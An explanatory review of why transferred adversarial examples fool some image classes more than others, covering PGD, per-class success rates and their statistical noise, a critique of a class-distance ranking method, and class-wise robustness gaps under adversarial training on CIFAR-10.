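# Why transferred adversarial examples fool some image classes more than others

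## Transferred adversarial examples and how to score them class by class

Adversarial transferability is the tendency of an image altered to fool one image-recognition model to fool other models as well. Researchers usually measure it as the share of altered images that a second model gets wrong. This share is an average over many classes of image, and altered images of some classes transfer much more readily than those of others. Studying the difference requires a score for each class and enough images in each class to make the scores reliable.

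An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns an image one label, or class, from a fixed list. The network computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10, a popular collection of tiny photographs, has ten classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000, many of them animal species and breeds.

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines an altered image x′ as an adversarial example of the original x if the model misclassifies x′ and the distance between the two is at most a small number ε, the perturbation budget. The most common distance for images is the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so under a budget of 8/255 a pixel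 value of 120 can change to anything between 112 and 128.

### Projected gradient descent

Most of the experiments in this field make their adversarial examples with projected gradient descent (PGD) or a close relative. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Training a network means adjusting its parameters until its loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, becomes small. PGD leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image until the loss becomes large. It repeats one update:

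$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, x^t the altered image after t steps, y the true class and θ the network's parameters. L is the loss, normally the cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives the true class a lower probability. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same step size α. S is the set of changes that the budget allows. If a step goes outside the budget, the projection Π moves the result to the nearest image whose change from x is in S.

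With a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, a pixel value that moves the same way every time reaches its limit after four steps, and the projection then cancels any further movement in that direction. Over ten steps, the other pixel values can still change direction as the gradient changes. The attack often starts at a random point inside the allowed set instead of at x. The starting point matters little. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses for any one image were close together. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. Its iterated form, I-FGSM, is PGD without the random start.

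The update above is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to predict a particular wrong class, so they replace y with that class and subtract the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that class.

### Attacking a model one cannot see

PGD needs the model's gradient, which can't be computed without its parameters. An attacker who has the parameters can mount a white-box attack, where the image is made and tested on the same model. But someone trying to fool a commercial service doesn't have them. They could send the service many images and learn from its answers, but so many queries may give them away. In a transfer attack, the attacker avoids those queries by running PGD on their own model, the surrogate, and submitting only the finished image to the unseen model, the victim. Zhao, Zhang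 and colleagues (2023) regard transfer as a realistic threat for this reason in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was the first extensive study of transfer on ImageNet. The researchers used 100 images and made untargeted examples on each of five networks in turn. With their optimization-based attack, between 61% and 95% of the examples made on one network fooled each of the other four, though the changes to the images were large by later standards. Targeted examples almost never made another network predict the target class unless they were made on several surrogates at once. Both targeted and untargeted examples made this way also fooled Clarifai.com, an image-recognition service whose model and training data the researchers knew nothing about.

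Targeted transfer is still harder than untargeted transfer. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while it computes the gradient, using ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, as the surrogate. The untargeted version fooled a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 54.3% of the time. The targeted version made the same transformer predict the attacker's chosen class 4.4% of the time.

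### The success rate of a class

Write f_s for the surrogate, f_v for the victim and x′ᵢ for the adversarial example that the attacker makes from image xᵢ on the surrogate. For a class k, let C_k be the set of images of that class that both models get right before the attack:

$$C_k = \{\, i : y_i = k,\ f_s(x_i) = k,\ f_v(x_i) = k \,\}$$

With n_k images in C_k, the per-class success rate is the share of them that the victim gets wrong after the attack:

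$$r_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in C_k} \mathbf{1}\left(f_v(x'_i) \neq k\right)$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not.

Comparing classes is meaningful only if the count is restricted to C_k. Suppose the victim recognizes 95% of clean bus images and 60% of clean fox images. Without the restriction, an attack that does nothing would "succeed" on 5% of buses and 40% of foxes, making foxes appear eight times as vulnerable. The surrogate must also classify the image correctly, because an image it already misclassifies leaves the attack nothing to do. Liu and colleagues kept only images that all five of their networks classified correctly, reasoning that transfer between models means little if they fail on the original image.

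Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original image must be classified correctly. Zhao and colleagues used only images that all four of their convolutional networks classified correctly, but the vision transformer they added as an extra victim classified only 94.7% of these clean images correctly. PGD's reported success rate against that transformer is 21.2%. Since the formula counts every wrong answer, as much as 5.3 points of this may come from images that the transformer already misclassified without the perturbation. These errors have little effect on an average but could determine the ranking in a table by class, because they are concentrated in the classes that are hard for the model.

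But the condition also removes most images from the hardest classes, leaving only the easy images. A hard class's score is therefore based on fewer images than an easy class's score, and it may understate how readily a typical image of the class would transfer.

### Classes that lose images and classes that receive them

An untargeted attack that succeeds involves two classes. The source class is the true class of the image. The destination class is the wrong class that the victim gives it. A confusion table shows both at once. In this invented example an attacker makes 100 adversarial examples from each of three classes, and both models recognized all the originals:

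| True class | Victim answers fox | Victim answers wolf | Victim answers bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Wolf | 35 | 60 | 5 |
| Bus | 4 | 6 | 90 |

The rows give the source side. The victim model misclassifies 60 of the 100 fox images, 40 of the 100 wolf images and 10 of the 100 bus images, so the per-class success rates are 60%, 40% and 10%. The columns, without the diagonal, give the destination side. The model wrongly labels 56 images as wolf, 39 as fox and 15 as bus. Fox is the most vulnerable class, but wolf is the most common wrong answer. A study that lists the labels victim models most often give to attacked images is measuring the columns, and its list may not include any vulnerable classes. The column totals also depend on how many images each row contains, so a class can be a frequent wrong answer merely because the test set has many images of a similar class.

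*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2022) measured both sides in this way on CIFAR-10, using the diagonal of the table for the source classes and the column sums for the destinations. (The paper calls the destination the "target class", although its attack was untargeted.) It also reported the average number of PGD steps needed to make the model misclassify an image of each class, which is a finer measure than success or failure at a fixed number of steps. The classes that attracted more of the adversarial examples tended to be less robust. But this was a white-box attack on one adversarially trained model, meaning one trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels, so the pattern may not hold when examples transfer between models.

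In a targeted attack, the victim model may predict neither the true class nor the attacker's target. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) counts this outcome as untargeted transfer. The destination class is always the one the victim predicts, even if the attacker chose another.

### Summaries of unevenness, and what chance does to them

Three numbers commonly sum up how uneven a set of per-class rates is. The worst class is the highest success rate in the set, 60% in the table above. The range is the highest rate minus the lowest, here 50 points. The standard deviation is the typical distance of a class from the average:

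$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

where K is the number of classes and r̄ the mean of their rates. In the example r̄ is 36.7% and s is 20.5 points.

Work on the robustness of single models uses the same summaries, except that a low score, rather than a high one, is bad. *GF-Score* (2026) defines one index as the range of per-class robustness scores and another as the score of the weakest class. It justifies the second by the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging an arrangement by its worst-off member. Average accuracy can stay nearly the same when accuracy on the worst class changes a lot. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, *WAT* (2023) found that giving one class more weight in training raised the worst class's accuracy under attack by 23.1%, while average accuracy under attack fell by 0.09%.

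The worst class and the range have a serious weakness, however: each depends on the most extreme classes, and with few images per class the extremes are largely luck. Ozbulak and colleagues tested transfer among seven ImageNet models. After they had discarded every image that any of the seven got wrong, 19,025 images remained for 1,000 classes, or about 19 per class. Imagine that every class had exactly the same true success rate, 50%. Each image is then a coin toss, and the observed rate of a class with 19 images has a standard deviation of

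$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{19}} \approx 0.115$$

or 11.5 points. The chance that at most 3 of the 19 tosses succeed is about 0.22%. That is tiny for any one class, but among 1,000 classes one should expect about two such cases, and about two more at the other end with 16 successes or more. The observed rates would run from roughly 16% to 84% although no class differed from any other. About ten classes would show rates of 79% or higher, enough to fill a "ten most vulnerable classes" list with nothing but noise.

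Real test sets are worse than this because their classes keep different numbers of images. In the same study, the bird classes kept about 33 images each and the crustacean classes about 15. If every class had a true rate of 50%, the standard deviation would be 8.7 points for a typical bird class and 12.8 for a typical crustacean class. Small classes are therefore more likely to land near the top or bottom of a ranking by chance.

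The problem is familiar from research on whether models treat groups of people equally. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that the usual summaries of differences between groups come out too high on average, because they ignore sampling error, and that they can show a disparity where the groups are in fact identical. For the variance, the square of the standard deviation, there is a simple correction. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), which traces it to the statistician William Cochran in 1954, subtracts the average sampling variance of the groups from the variance that one observes:

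$$\hat V = \max\left(0,\ V_{\text{observed}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat\sigma_k^2\right)$$

For a success rate, the sampling variance σ̂²_k is about r_k(1 − r_k)/(n_k − 1). Suppose the rates of 1,000 classes with 19 images each have a standard deviation of 15 points around a mean of 50%. The observed variance is 0.0225, of which sampling accounts for roughly 0.013. The remaining variance corresponds to a true standard deviation of about 10 points, so the classes do differ, but by about a third less than the observed 15 points.

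This correction estimates how much the classes differ overall, but not which ones are vulnerable. Identifying those requires either new images or larger groups. To test on new images, researchers can pick the worst classes on one half of the data and measure them again on the other half, where classes that were merely unlucky will move back towards the average. Rerunning the attack on the same images does not help, because each class still contains the same chance selection of images. Pooling related classes gives larger groups. The 59 bird classes together have 1,937 images, which reduces the standard deviation from chance to about 1 point, but the result then applies to birds in general and not to any one species. CIFAR-10 needs these remedies less because its test set has 1,000 images per class, so the standard deviation from chance is at most 1.6 points if the models classify them all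 correctly.

### What the general evaluations report

Two recent large evaluations of transfer attacks report results by attack and by victim model. Wang and colleagues review more than a hundred attacks and test them on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with perturbations of up to 16/255, mostly using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. I-FGSM fools that surrogate on 99.6% of the images. The same adversarial images fool VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time and the vision transformer 7.5% of the time. They attribute this drop to overfitting, in which the attack exploits peculiarities of the surrogate that other models lack. Newer attacks transfer far better, and the strongest in the review fools the transformer on 90.6% of the images.

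In a study published in September 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested 23 attacks against 11 defences on 5,000 ImageNet images. With the same budget and ResNet-50 surrogate as before, plain PGD succeeded on 79.6% of the images against the convolutional network DenseNet-121 and on 72.7% against VGG-19. It also changed the top label that the commercial service Google Cloud Vision gave to 55 of 100 images. The rates against DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 are about twice those that Wang and colleagues report for I-FGSM on comparable convolutional networks. However, the two studies used different images and slightly different victim models, and Wang and colleagues warn that the newer public versions of the ResNet models are more robust than the old ones. Success rates depend on the whole set-up, so a class that scores 60% in one study is not necessarily more vulnerable than a class that scores 40% in another.

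Neither evaluation breaks its success rates down by source class, and neither has enough images per class to do so usefully. With about one image per class, as in the 2026 benchmark, the only possible rates are 0% and 100%. Zhao and colleagues have about five per class. If the true rate were 50% in every class, about 31 of the 1,000 classes would score 100% by chance and another 31 would score zero. Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments five times on 1,000 images, one from each class, and the overall success rates barely changed. But 16 of the attacks involve no randomness and gave identical figures every time, which means that the images stayed the same. The repeats therefore don't show how much the results depend on the choice of images, only how much they vary with the attacks' own randomness.

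Zhao and colleagues do list the five wrong classes that the victim model predicts most often under each attack. PGD-like attacks that smooth the gradient or vary the input image spread the victim's predictions evenly over many classes. Attacks that train a second network to produce the perturbations concentrate them on a few, and one of these attacks makes the victim classify almost every image as "harp". Other common wrong predictions are richly textured things such as brain coral and jigsaw puzzles.

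## Predicting vulnerable classes from distances between classes

Researchers normally find per-class success rates by attacking every class and counting the successes. If the distances between classes determined which ones an attack would disturb, researchers could rank the classes before attacking them. In *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker can fool all classes equally well, and looked for the exceptions by measuring how far apart a model's classes lie. They hypothesized that an attacked image ends up in a class near its own.

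### Four distances

Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Pan and colleagues call this the feature space of the model, but they define the features as those of the input. The space for CIFAR-10 photographs therefore has 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in an image. The model supplies the labels, so a class consists of the images that the model assigns to it.

Three of the four distances reduce a class to its centre, the average position of its images. The first is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two centres. The second compares centres after t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map, has reduced the space to two dimensions. The third multiplies the Euclidean distance by a factor meant to reflect the angle between the centres. As printed, the formula takes the cosine of that angle's cosine, so the factor always lies between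 0.54 and 1 and is the same for centres in opposite directions as for centres in the same direction.

The fourth, the nearest-neighbour hopping distance, works with individual images. It counts the steps from an image to another class when each step may only go to a near neighbour:

1. For every image, find a fixed number of nearest neighbours.
2. Start from one image and collect its neighbours.
3. If the target class is not among them, collect the neighbours of those neighbours, skipping images already visited, and add one to the count.
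4. Repeat until the target class turns up.
5. Average the counts over the images of the starting class.

Suppose a fox image has only other foxes as neighbours, and one of those foxes has a wolf as a neighbour. The wolf class is then two hops away. Two classes that share a long border get a small hopping distance even if their centres are far apart. The distance can also differ between the two directions, since the nearest neighbour of an image may itself have other, nearer neighbours. (Attacks on image search apply a similar idea to pairs of images, which they select by Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two binary codes differ.)

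### The forbidden distance and the ranking

Pan and colleagues assume that every attack has a limited reach, which they call the forbidden distance, F_d. They claim that an attack can turn an image of class s into class t if and only if

$$d(c_s, c_t) \le F_d$$

The method computes a distance limit, F_d, from the average hopping distance in the training data. It then draws an edge between every two classes whose distance is within that limit. The resulting graph, called the "adversarial map", joins each class to the wrong answers an attack could produce. One lemma states that an attack can only move a class to one of its neighbours on the map, but its proof assumes the claim about F_d, so the lemma adds nothing to that claim.

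The ranking needs one more rule, that a nearer class is a likelier wrong answer. The probability that an image of class i ends up in class j is proportional to the inverse of the distance between them. If the probabilities for each source class add up to 1, this gives

$$P(c_j \mid c_i) = \frac{1/d(c_i,c_j)}{\sum_{l \neq i} 1/d(c_i,c_l)}, \qquad \mathrm{score}(c_j) = \sum_{i \neq j} P(c_j \mid c_i)$$

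The k classes with the highest scores are the "susceptible" ones. Take three classes with distances AB = 1, AC = 2 and BC = 2. From A, the inverse distances are 1 to B and 1/2 to C, which add up to 3/2, so B gets 2/3 of the probability and C gets 1/3. The other rows follow in the same way:

| Source class | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 2/3 | – | 1/3 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
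| Score | 7/6 | 7/6 | 2/3 |

A and B tie for most susceptible. A forbidden distance of 1.5 would exclude C from the map, and the method would predict that no attack can fool the model on an image of C.

Every row of the table is normalised to add up to 1, which removes any difference between the source classes, so the score ranks only the destination classes. Class C is farther from the others than they are from each other, which ought to make its images harder to push into another class, yet its row has the same total as the rows for A and B. Pan and colleagues use the term "target classes" in places, but in their abstract they promise to find classes "that are more easily subverted", which most readers will take to mean the classes whose images are misclassified.

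The sum works only if the attack moves equally many images out of every class, which assumes an answer to the question they started from. They justify the sum by treating the classes as independent events, but this doesn't make those numbers equal. If the attack moves 90 images out of A, 30 out of B and 60 out of C, the probabilities in the table imply that B receives 90 images and A receives 50, although their scores are equal.

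### Experiments on four models

Pan and colleagues tested the method on four models, each with ten classes. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), they used a small network with one layer between input and output, which reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 89% on Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they used a simplified version of an early ImageNet network, with 72% accuracy, and ResNet-32, with 82%. They attacked the models with the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with ε from 0.01 to 2.0. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 1, the common limit of 8/255 is about 0.03 and an ε of 1 can turn black into white, so much of the range goes far beyond what most researchers would accept as a slight change.

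They defend using a single attack because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models. Transfer suggests that one attack will work on several models, but it does not show that different attacks favour the same classes. They also attacked each model directly, so these are white-box results.

They compared entropies to choose among the four distances. Entropy, −Σ P log P, is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, as when each of the nine wrong classes has probability 1/9. Weighting the classes by distance lowers it, and the hopping distance lowered it the most on all four models. This is weak evidence that the hopping distance predicts best, because entropy measures how concentrated the probabilities are, not whether they fall on the right classes. In the three-class example, an even split between the wrong answers for class A has an entropy of 1 bit. A split of 2/3 for B and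 1/3 for C has 0.92 bits, and so does the reverse split. The proof that entropy falls when images go to near classes also contains an error. It assumes that −P log P shrinks as P grows, but it grows until P reaches about 0.37.

As ε increased, entropy usually rose and then levelled off once the attack had fooled the model on nearly every image. On CIFAR-10 it eventually fell again, and Pan and colleagues found that the model classified some images correctly again under a larger perturbation. It classified one frog as a deer at ε = 0.1 but as a frog again at ε = 0.2. Because the attack takes only one step, a larger ε may overshoot the region of the wrong class.

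They tested the forbidden distance by measuring how many hops the misclassified images had travelled. The average rose with ε but stayed below F_d on all four models, and they took this to confirm the limit. But the average can stay below the limit even if many individual images exceed it. Since F_d is based on an average distance, an attack that merely tends to move images to nearby classes could produce the same result.

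The last experiment tested the ranking. Pan and colleagues report an accuracy, which appears to be the share of adversarial examples whose wrong label is among the top k classes. This accuracy necessarily rises with k, so they wanted a short list that still had high accuracy. The best compromise on every model was k = 4, which gave an accuracy of 99.9% for ResNet-32 and 94.4% for the other CIFAR-10 model, but only 64.8% for Fashion-MNIST and 55.3% for MNIST. If the wrong labels were spread evenly, any four of the ten classes would cover 40% of them.

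Distances between classes predict vulnerable classes poorly on MNIST because, as Pan and colleagues observed, each digit had its own set of wrong answers, so almost every class was susceptible. *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports the same pattern. More than half of the misclassified 4s became 9s, for example, while misclassified 1s most often became 7s. Distance may still predict which class each digit is mistaken for, but a single list of vulnerable classes for the whole model cannot show this because the scores are nearly equal.

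Pan and colleagues also claim to outperform two earlier methods on CIFAR-10, for which they give accuracies of 71.5% and 92.6%. The comparison is invalid because both figures match AUC scores, not accuracies, that *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports for detectors that separate attacked images from clean ones. An AUC score is the probability that a detector correctly ranks a random pair of one clean and one attacked image, and it doesn't measure which wrong label the attacked image receives. The 2017 paper also reports AUC scores of 98.0 and 99.7 against this attack with a better detector.

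### Why attacks drift towards near classes

The hypothesis behind the method has held up better than the tests of it. Hou, Han and Li (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with 20 steps of PGD and found that over 40% of the dog images became cats. An even spread over the nine wrong classes would give 11%. They also derived the reason from the gradient. The last layer of a classifier holds one vector w_j for each class and compares it with z, the network's internal representation of the image. For an image of class i to which the model gives class j the probability p_j, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z is

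$$\nabla_z L = \sum_{j \neq i} p_j \, (w_j - w_i)$$

An untargeted attack moves the image towards every wrong class, weighting each class by the probability the model already gives it. (Hou and colleagues leave out the w_i term, which does not change the relative weights.) If the model gives a dog image a 3% probability of being a cat and a 0.1% probability of being a truck, cat gets thirty times the weight of truck, and every step towards cat increases its weight. The attack therefore behaves much like a targeted attack on the most similar class.

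Universal perturbations are an exception. These are single patterns that an attacker adds to every image, and *FG-UAP* (2022) found that they make the model assign most images to a few dominant classes, whatever the images' original classes. The most common of these was the class that the model assigns to the pattern itself.

An attack that tends to reach near classes may still be able to reach far ones. *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) measured how large a change a targeted attack needs to get from one class to another for the pairs of digits in MNIST, though the attack was too slow for large experiments. A theorem in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) shows that if the density of each class stays bounded as the number of dimensions grows, the ratio of this change to the change needed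 to cause any error approaches 1. For large images, then, an attacker who knows the model should need hardly any more change to reach a chosen class than to cause any error. This is a strong argument against a general limit on how far apart two classes can be for an attack to succeed, though a single FGSM step may well fail to reach some classes.

### Distance and the classes that lose images

Distances between classes can also help predict which source classes are vulnerable, provided that normalisation does not remove the differences between those classes. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured the distances between class centres in the last hidden layer of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Classes with a smaller average distance to the others had lower accuracy under attack, while the spread of images within a class showed no such relation. With only ten classes, this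 correlation is suggestive at best. But they also trained one model on cats with horses, deer, dogs and birds, and another on the same cat images with planes, ships, trucks and cars. Under attack, cat was the least accurate class in the first model and the most accurate in the second.

The average distance also doesn't distinguish between images leaving a class and images arriving in it, so it would rank the same class first for both. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, found that different classes ranked first when they averaged the predictions of several adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models under PGD with a budget of 8/255. Deer had the fewest correct classifications, while cat received the most images from other classes. Cat was also an easier target than deer in a separate targeted attack. Medi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that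 cat images vary so much that the region of the class borders on almost every other class. They describe cat as more vulnerable to targeted attacks, but deer is more vulnerable if vulnerability means losing images to other classes.

To predict which classes transferred attacks will fool, the distances between classes would have to be similar in the surrogate and the victim. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, offer some evidence that they are. They trained vision transformers from different random starting points and compared the angles between the class vectors in the last layer. On CIFAR-10, the angles in one model correlated with those in another at 0.80 to 0.99. In a toy task where they controlled how models arranged their features, attacks transferred 5% of the time between models with different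 arrangements and 98% of the time between models with nearly identical ones. The angles also predicted which other classes' scores a perturbation would raise or lower, but the correlation fell from 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions to 0.16 when it had ten. The geometry of the last layer may explain much less in a network with enough dimensions for all its classes.

If the arrangement of classes reflects what they look like, an attacker might not need a surrogate to estimate it. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) estimates how similar classes are from their names alone, using pretrained language and text-image models. Across three vision architectures and five attacks, these similarities were a good guide to which target classes would be easy or hard to reach.

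## Cats and cars in CIFAR-10: uneven robustness in balanced data

Among the ten classes of CIFAR-10, cats closely resemble several others, while cars closely resemble only trucks. Although every class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images, classifiers make far more errors on cats than on cars. The difference is largest in models trained to resist attacks, where it is often 40 to 50 percentage points, far more than chance could produce.

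### Adversarial training

An ordinary classifier has almost no resistance to PGD. Adversarial training, the most common defence, makes the attack a part of the training. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current network. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels. The next batch meets a fresh attack on the new parameters. Written as one problem, the aim is

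$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

where δ is the change to the image and S the set of changes that the budget allows. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. TRADES, a popular variant, trains on the clean images and adds a penalty when the attack changes the network's predictions. A weight on the penalty sets the balance between accuracy on clean images and robustness.

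The objective is an average over all images. If a network can't become robust on every class, training can still lower the average by improving the classes that are easiest to improve, without improving the rest.

### Errors before and after

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a PreAct-ResNet18 both normally and with adversarial training, then attacked both versions using 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. In the table below, the standard error is the share of clean images that a model gets wrong. The robust error is the share it gets wrong under attack, including images it already got wrong without the attack. The last column, calculated from the two before it, excludes those images, which makes it the white-box counterpart of the per-class success rate.

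| Class | Standard error, ordinary training | Standard error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training | Attack success on correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% | 73.5% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 74.7% | 68.1% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 68.4% | 58.8% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% | 54.0% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 51.5% | 44.5% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 47.0% | 41.2% |
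| Plane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 44.9% | 37.6% |
| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 42.3% | 36.2% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% | 36.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% | 30.0% |

After adversarial training, the model misclassified 6.1% of clean car images and 34.3% of attacked ones, compared with 34.8% and 82.7% for cat images. (The paper's text gives 32.8% and 82.4% for cats, but the difference doesn't affect the comparison.) Excluding images the model misclassified before the attack narrows the gap between cats and cars under attack only from 48 points to 43.

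It is less certain which class is the least robust. On a larger network, a Wide ResNet, cat again had the highest robust error, at 77.2% compared with 75.5% for deer. But part of cat's reputation as the most vulnerable class comes from images that models misclassify even without an attack. Among correctly classified images, the attack succeeded about equally often on cats (69.8%) and deer (70.3%). Deer also had the fewest correct classifications in the models that Medi and colleagues averaged.

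Xu and colleagues attribute the disparity to adversarial training because the ordinary model had a robust error of 100% in every class. This is weak evidence, because an attack that fools a model on every image cannot reveal differences between classes. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a weaker attack on an ordinary ResNet-56. The model kept an average accuracy of 59.5%, and cat was again the worst class.

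The clean images allow a fairer comparison. On these, adversarial training widened the gap between cat and car from 9.5 points to 28.7. But it multiplied car's error by 3.4 and cat's by 3.1, so the gap did not widen in proportion. Xu and colleagues ask whether the larger gap is just a by-product of a less accurate classifier, and they built a theoretical model to find out.

### One compact class and one spread-out class

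The model has two equally common classes, −1 and +1, and d features. Each class follows a normal distribution around its own centre:

$$x \sim \mathcal N(-\mu,\ \sigma^2 I)\ \text{ if } y=-1, \qquad x \sim \mathcal N(\mu,\ K^2\sigma^2 I)\ \text{ if } y=+1, \qquad \mu = (\eta,\dots,\eta)$$

Since K is greater than 1, class +1 is more spread out, and this is what makes it the harder class. The argument then runs as follows:

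1. The best linear classifier gives every feature the same weight, because all the features are equally informative. It adds up the features and compares the sum with a threshold, so ordinary and adversarial training can differ only in where they put the threshold.
2. Ordinary training minimises the average error on clean data. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the errors of the two classes come out as

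$$R_{-1} = \Phi\left(A - K\sqrt{A^2+q}\right), \quad R_{+1} = \Phi\left(-KA + \sqrt{A^2+q}\right), \quad A = \frac{2\sqrt d\,\eta}{(K^2-1)\,\sigma}, \quad q = \frac{2\ln K}{K^2-1}$$

3. The second error is larger than the first. If the spreads were equal, the errors would be too.
4. An attacker with budget ε does the most damage by subtracting ε from every feature of a +1 image and adding ε to every feature of a −1 image. This moves both centres towards each other by ε per feature.
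5. Adversarial training therefore solves the same problem as ordinary training, but with η − ε in place of η. The solution has a threshold nearer to the centre of the spread-out class.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Take one feature, with η = 2, σ = 1, K = 2 and ε = 1. Ordinary training puts the threshold at −0.34 and adversarial training puts it at 0.24, which gives these errors:

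| | Compact class | Spread-out class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, ordinary training | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Clean data, adversarial training | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |
| Under attack, ordinary training | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Under attack, adversarial training | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

Under attack, the ordinary classifier has almost the same error on both classes. Adversarial training lowers the average error by 2.3 points, raising the error of the spread-out class by 10 points and cutting that of the compact class by 15. The average falls because the attack pushes both classes towards the old threshold, leaving about twice as many images of the compact class right beside it. Moving the threshold away from the compact class therefore corrects more errors in that class than it adds in the other. On clean data, the gap between the classes more than doubles, although the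 average error rises by less than two points. Lower overall accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain the wider gap, at least in this idealised case.

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, whereas in the theory it raises clean accuracy for the easy class. Xu and colleagues fix this mismatch by adding to the theory many weak features that an attack within the budget can reverse. An ordinary classifier uses these non-robust features, but an adversarially trained one has to ignore them, so both of the theory's classes lose accuracy, and the spread-out class loses more.

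The theory shows that adversarial training can produce a gap, but it assumes that the hard classes are the spread-out ones. Lee and colleagues found no relation between a class's spread and its accuracy under attack. They changed the model so that the distance between the class centres could vary, and proved that the gap shrinks as the centres move apart. They also trained two-class models on bird against deer, horse and truck in turn. The farther the other class was from bird, the more accurate the model was on birds and the smaller the gap.

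Distance cannot create a gap between only two classes, though, since each is equally far from the other. Their theorem still requires one class to be more spread out. With three classes in a row, the middle one is the hardest even if all three are equally spread out. Cat is in a similar position among dogs, deer and birds.

### Training settings, similar classes and difficult photographs

If the ranking of classes came from a quirk of training, different settings should produce different rankings. Benz and colleagues replaced the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, with Adam, cut the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) tenfold, and let the learning rate rise and fall in cycles. The cosine similarity between the resulting patterns of strong and weak classes, which is 1 for identical patterns, stayed above 0.97. Across different network designs, it stayed above 0.93 on CIFAR-10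 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Training settings are therefore an unlikely cause of the ranking on clean images, but these comparisons used clean accuracy, so they are weaker evidence about the ranking under attack.

In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) call a class vulnerable if its accuracy under attack is below the model's average, a much looser definition than "well above the average success rate". They trained Wide ResNets with four kinds of adversarial training and applied five attacks to each. Cat had the lowest accuracy and car the highest in all 20 combinations, which is too consistent to be a coincidence, even though some of the margins were tiny. Under one attack, which used only 200 images per class, the TRADES model scored 38.5% on cats and 39.0% on birds.

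The size of the gap depends a good deal on the attack. Some defended models give similar probabilities to many classes, which makes it hard for PGD to find a useful direction. Tian and colleagues sharpened these probabilities before computing the gradient. With one of the four defences, this lowered accuracy from 47.9% to 23.0% on deer and from 34.5% to 17.6% on cats, while accuracy on cars fell by only 7.5 points. A weak attack can therefore make the hard classes look safer than they are.

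Similarity between classes is the best-supported explanation. Benz and colleagues found that their ordinary model was least accurate on cats and dogs, and that it mostly mistook them for each other, about equally often in both directions. In CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 classes into 20 families such as people and reptiles, most errors stayed within a family. These error tables show where misclassified images go, but not whether the neighbouring class causes the errors, because an image pushed out of its class for any reason would probably land in the nearest one.

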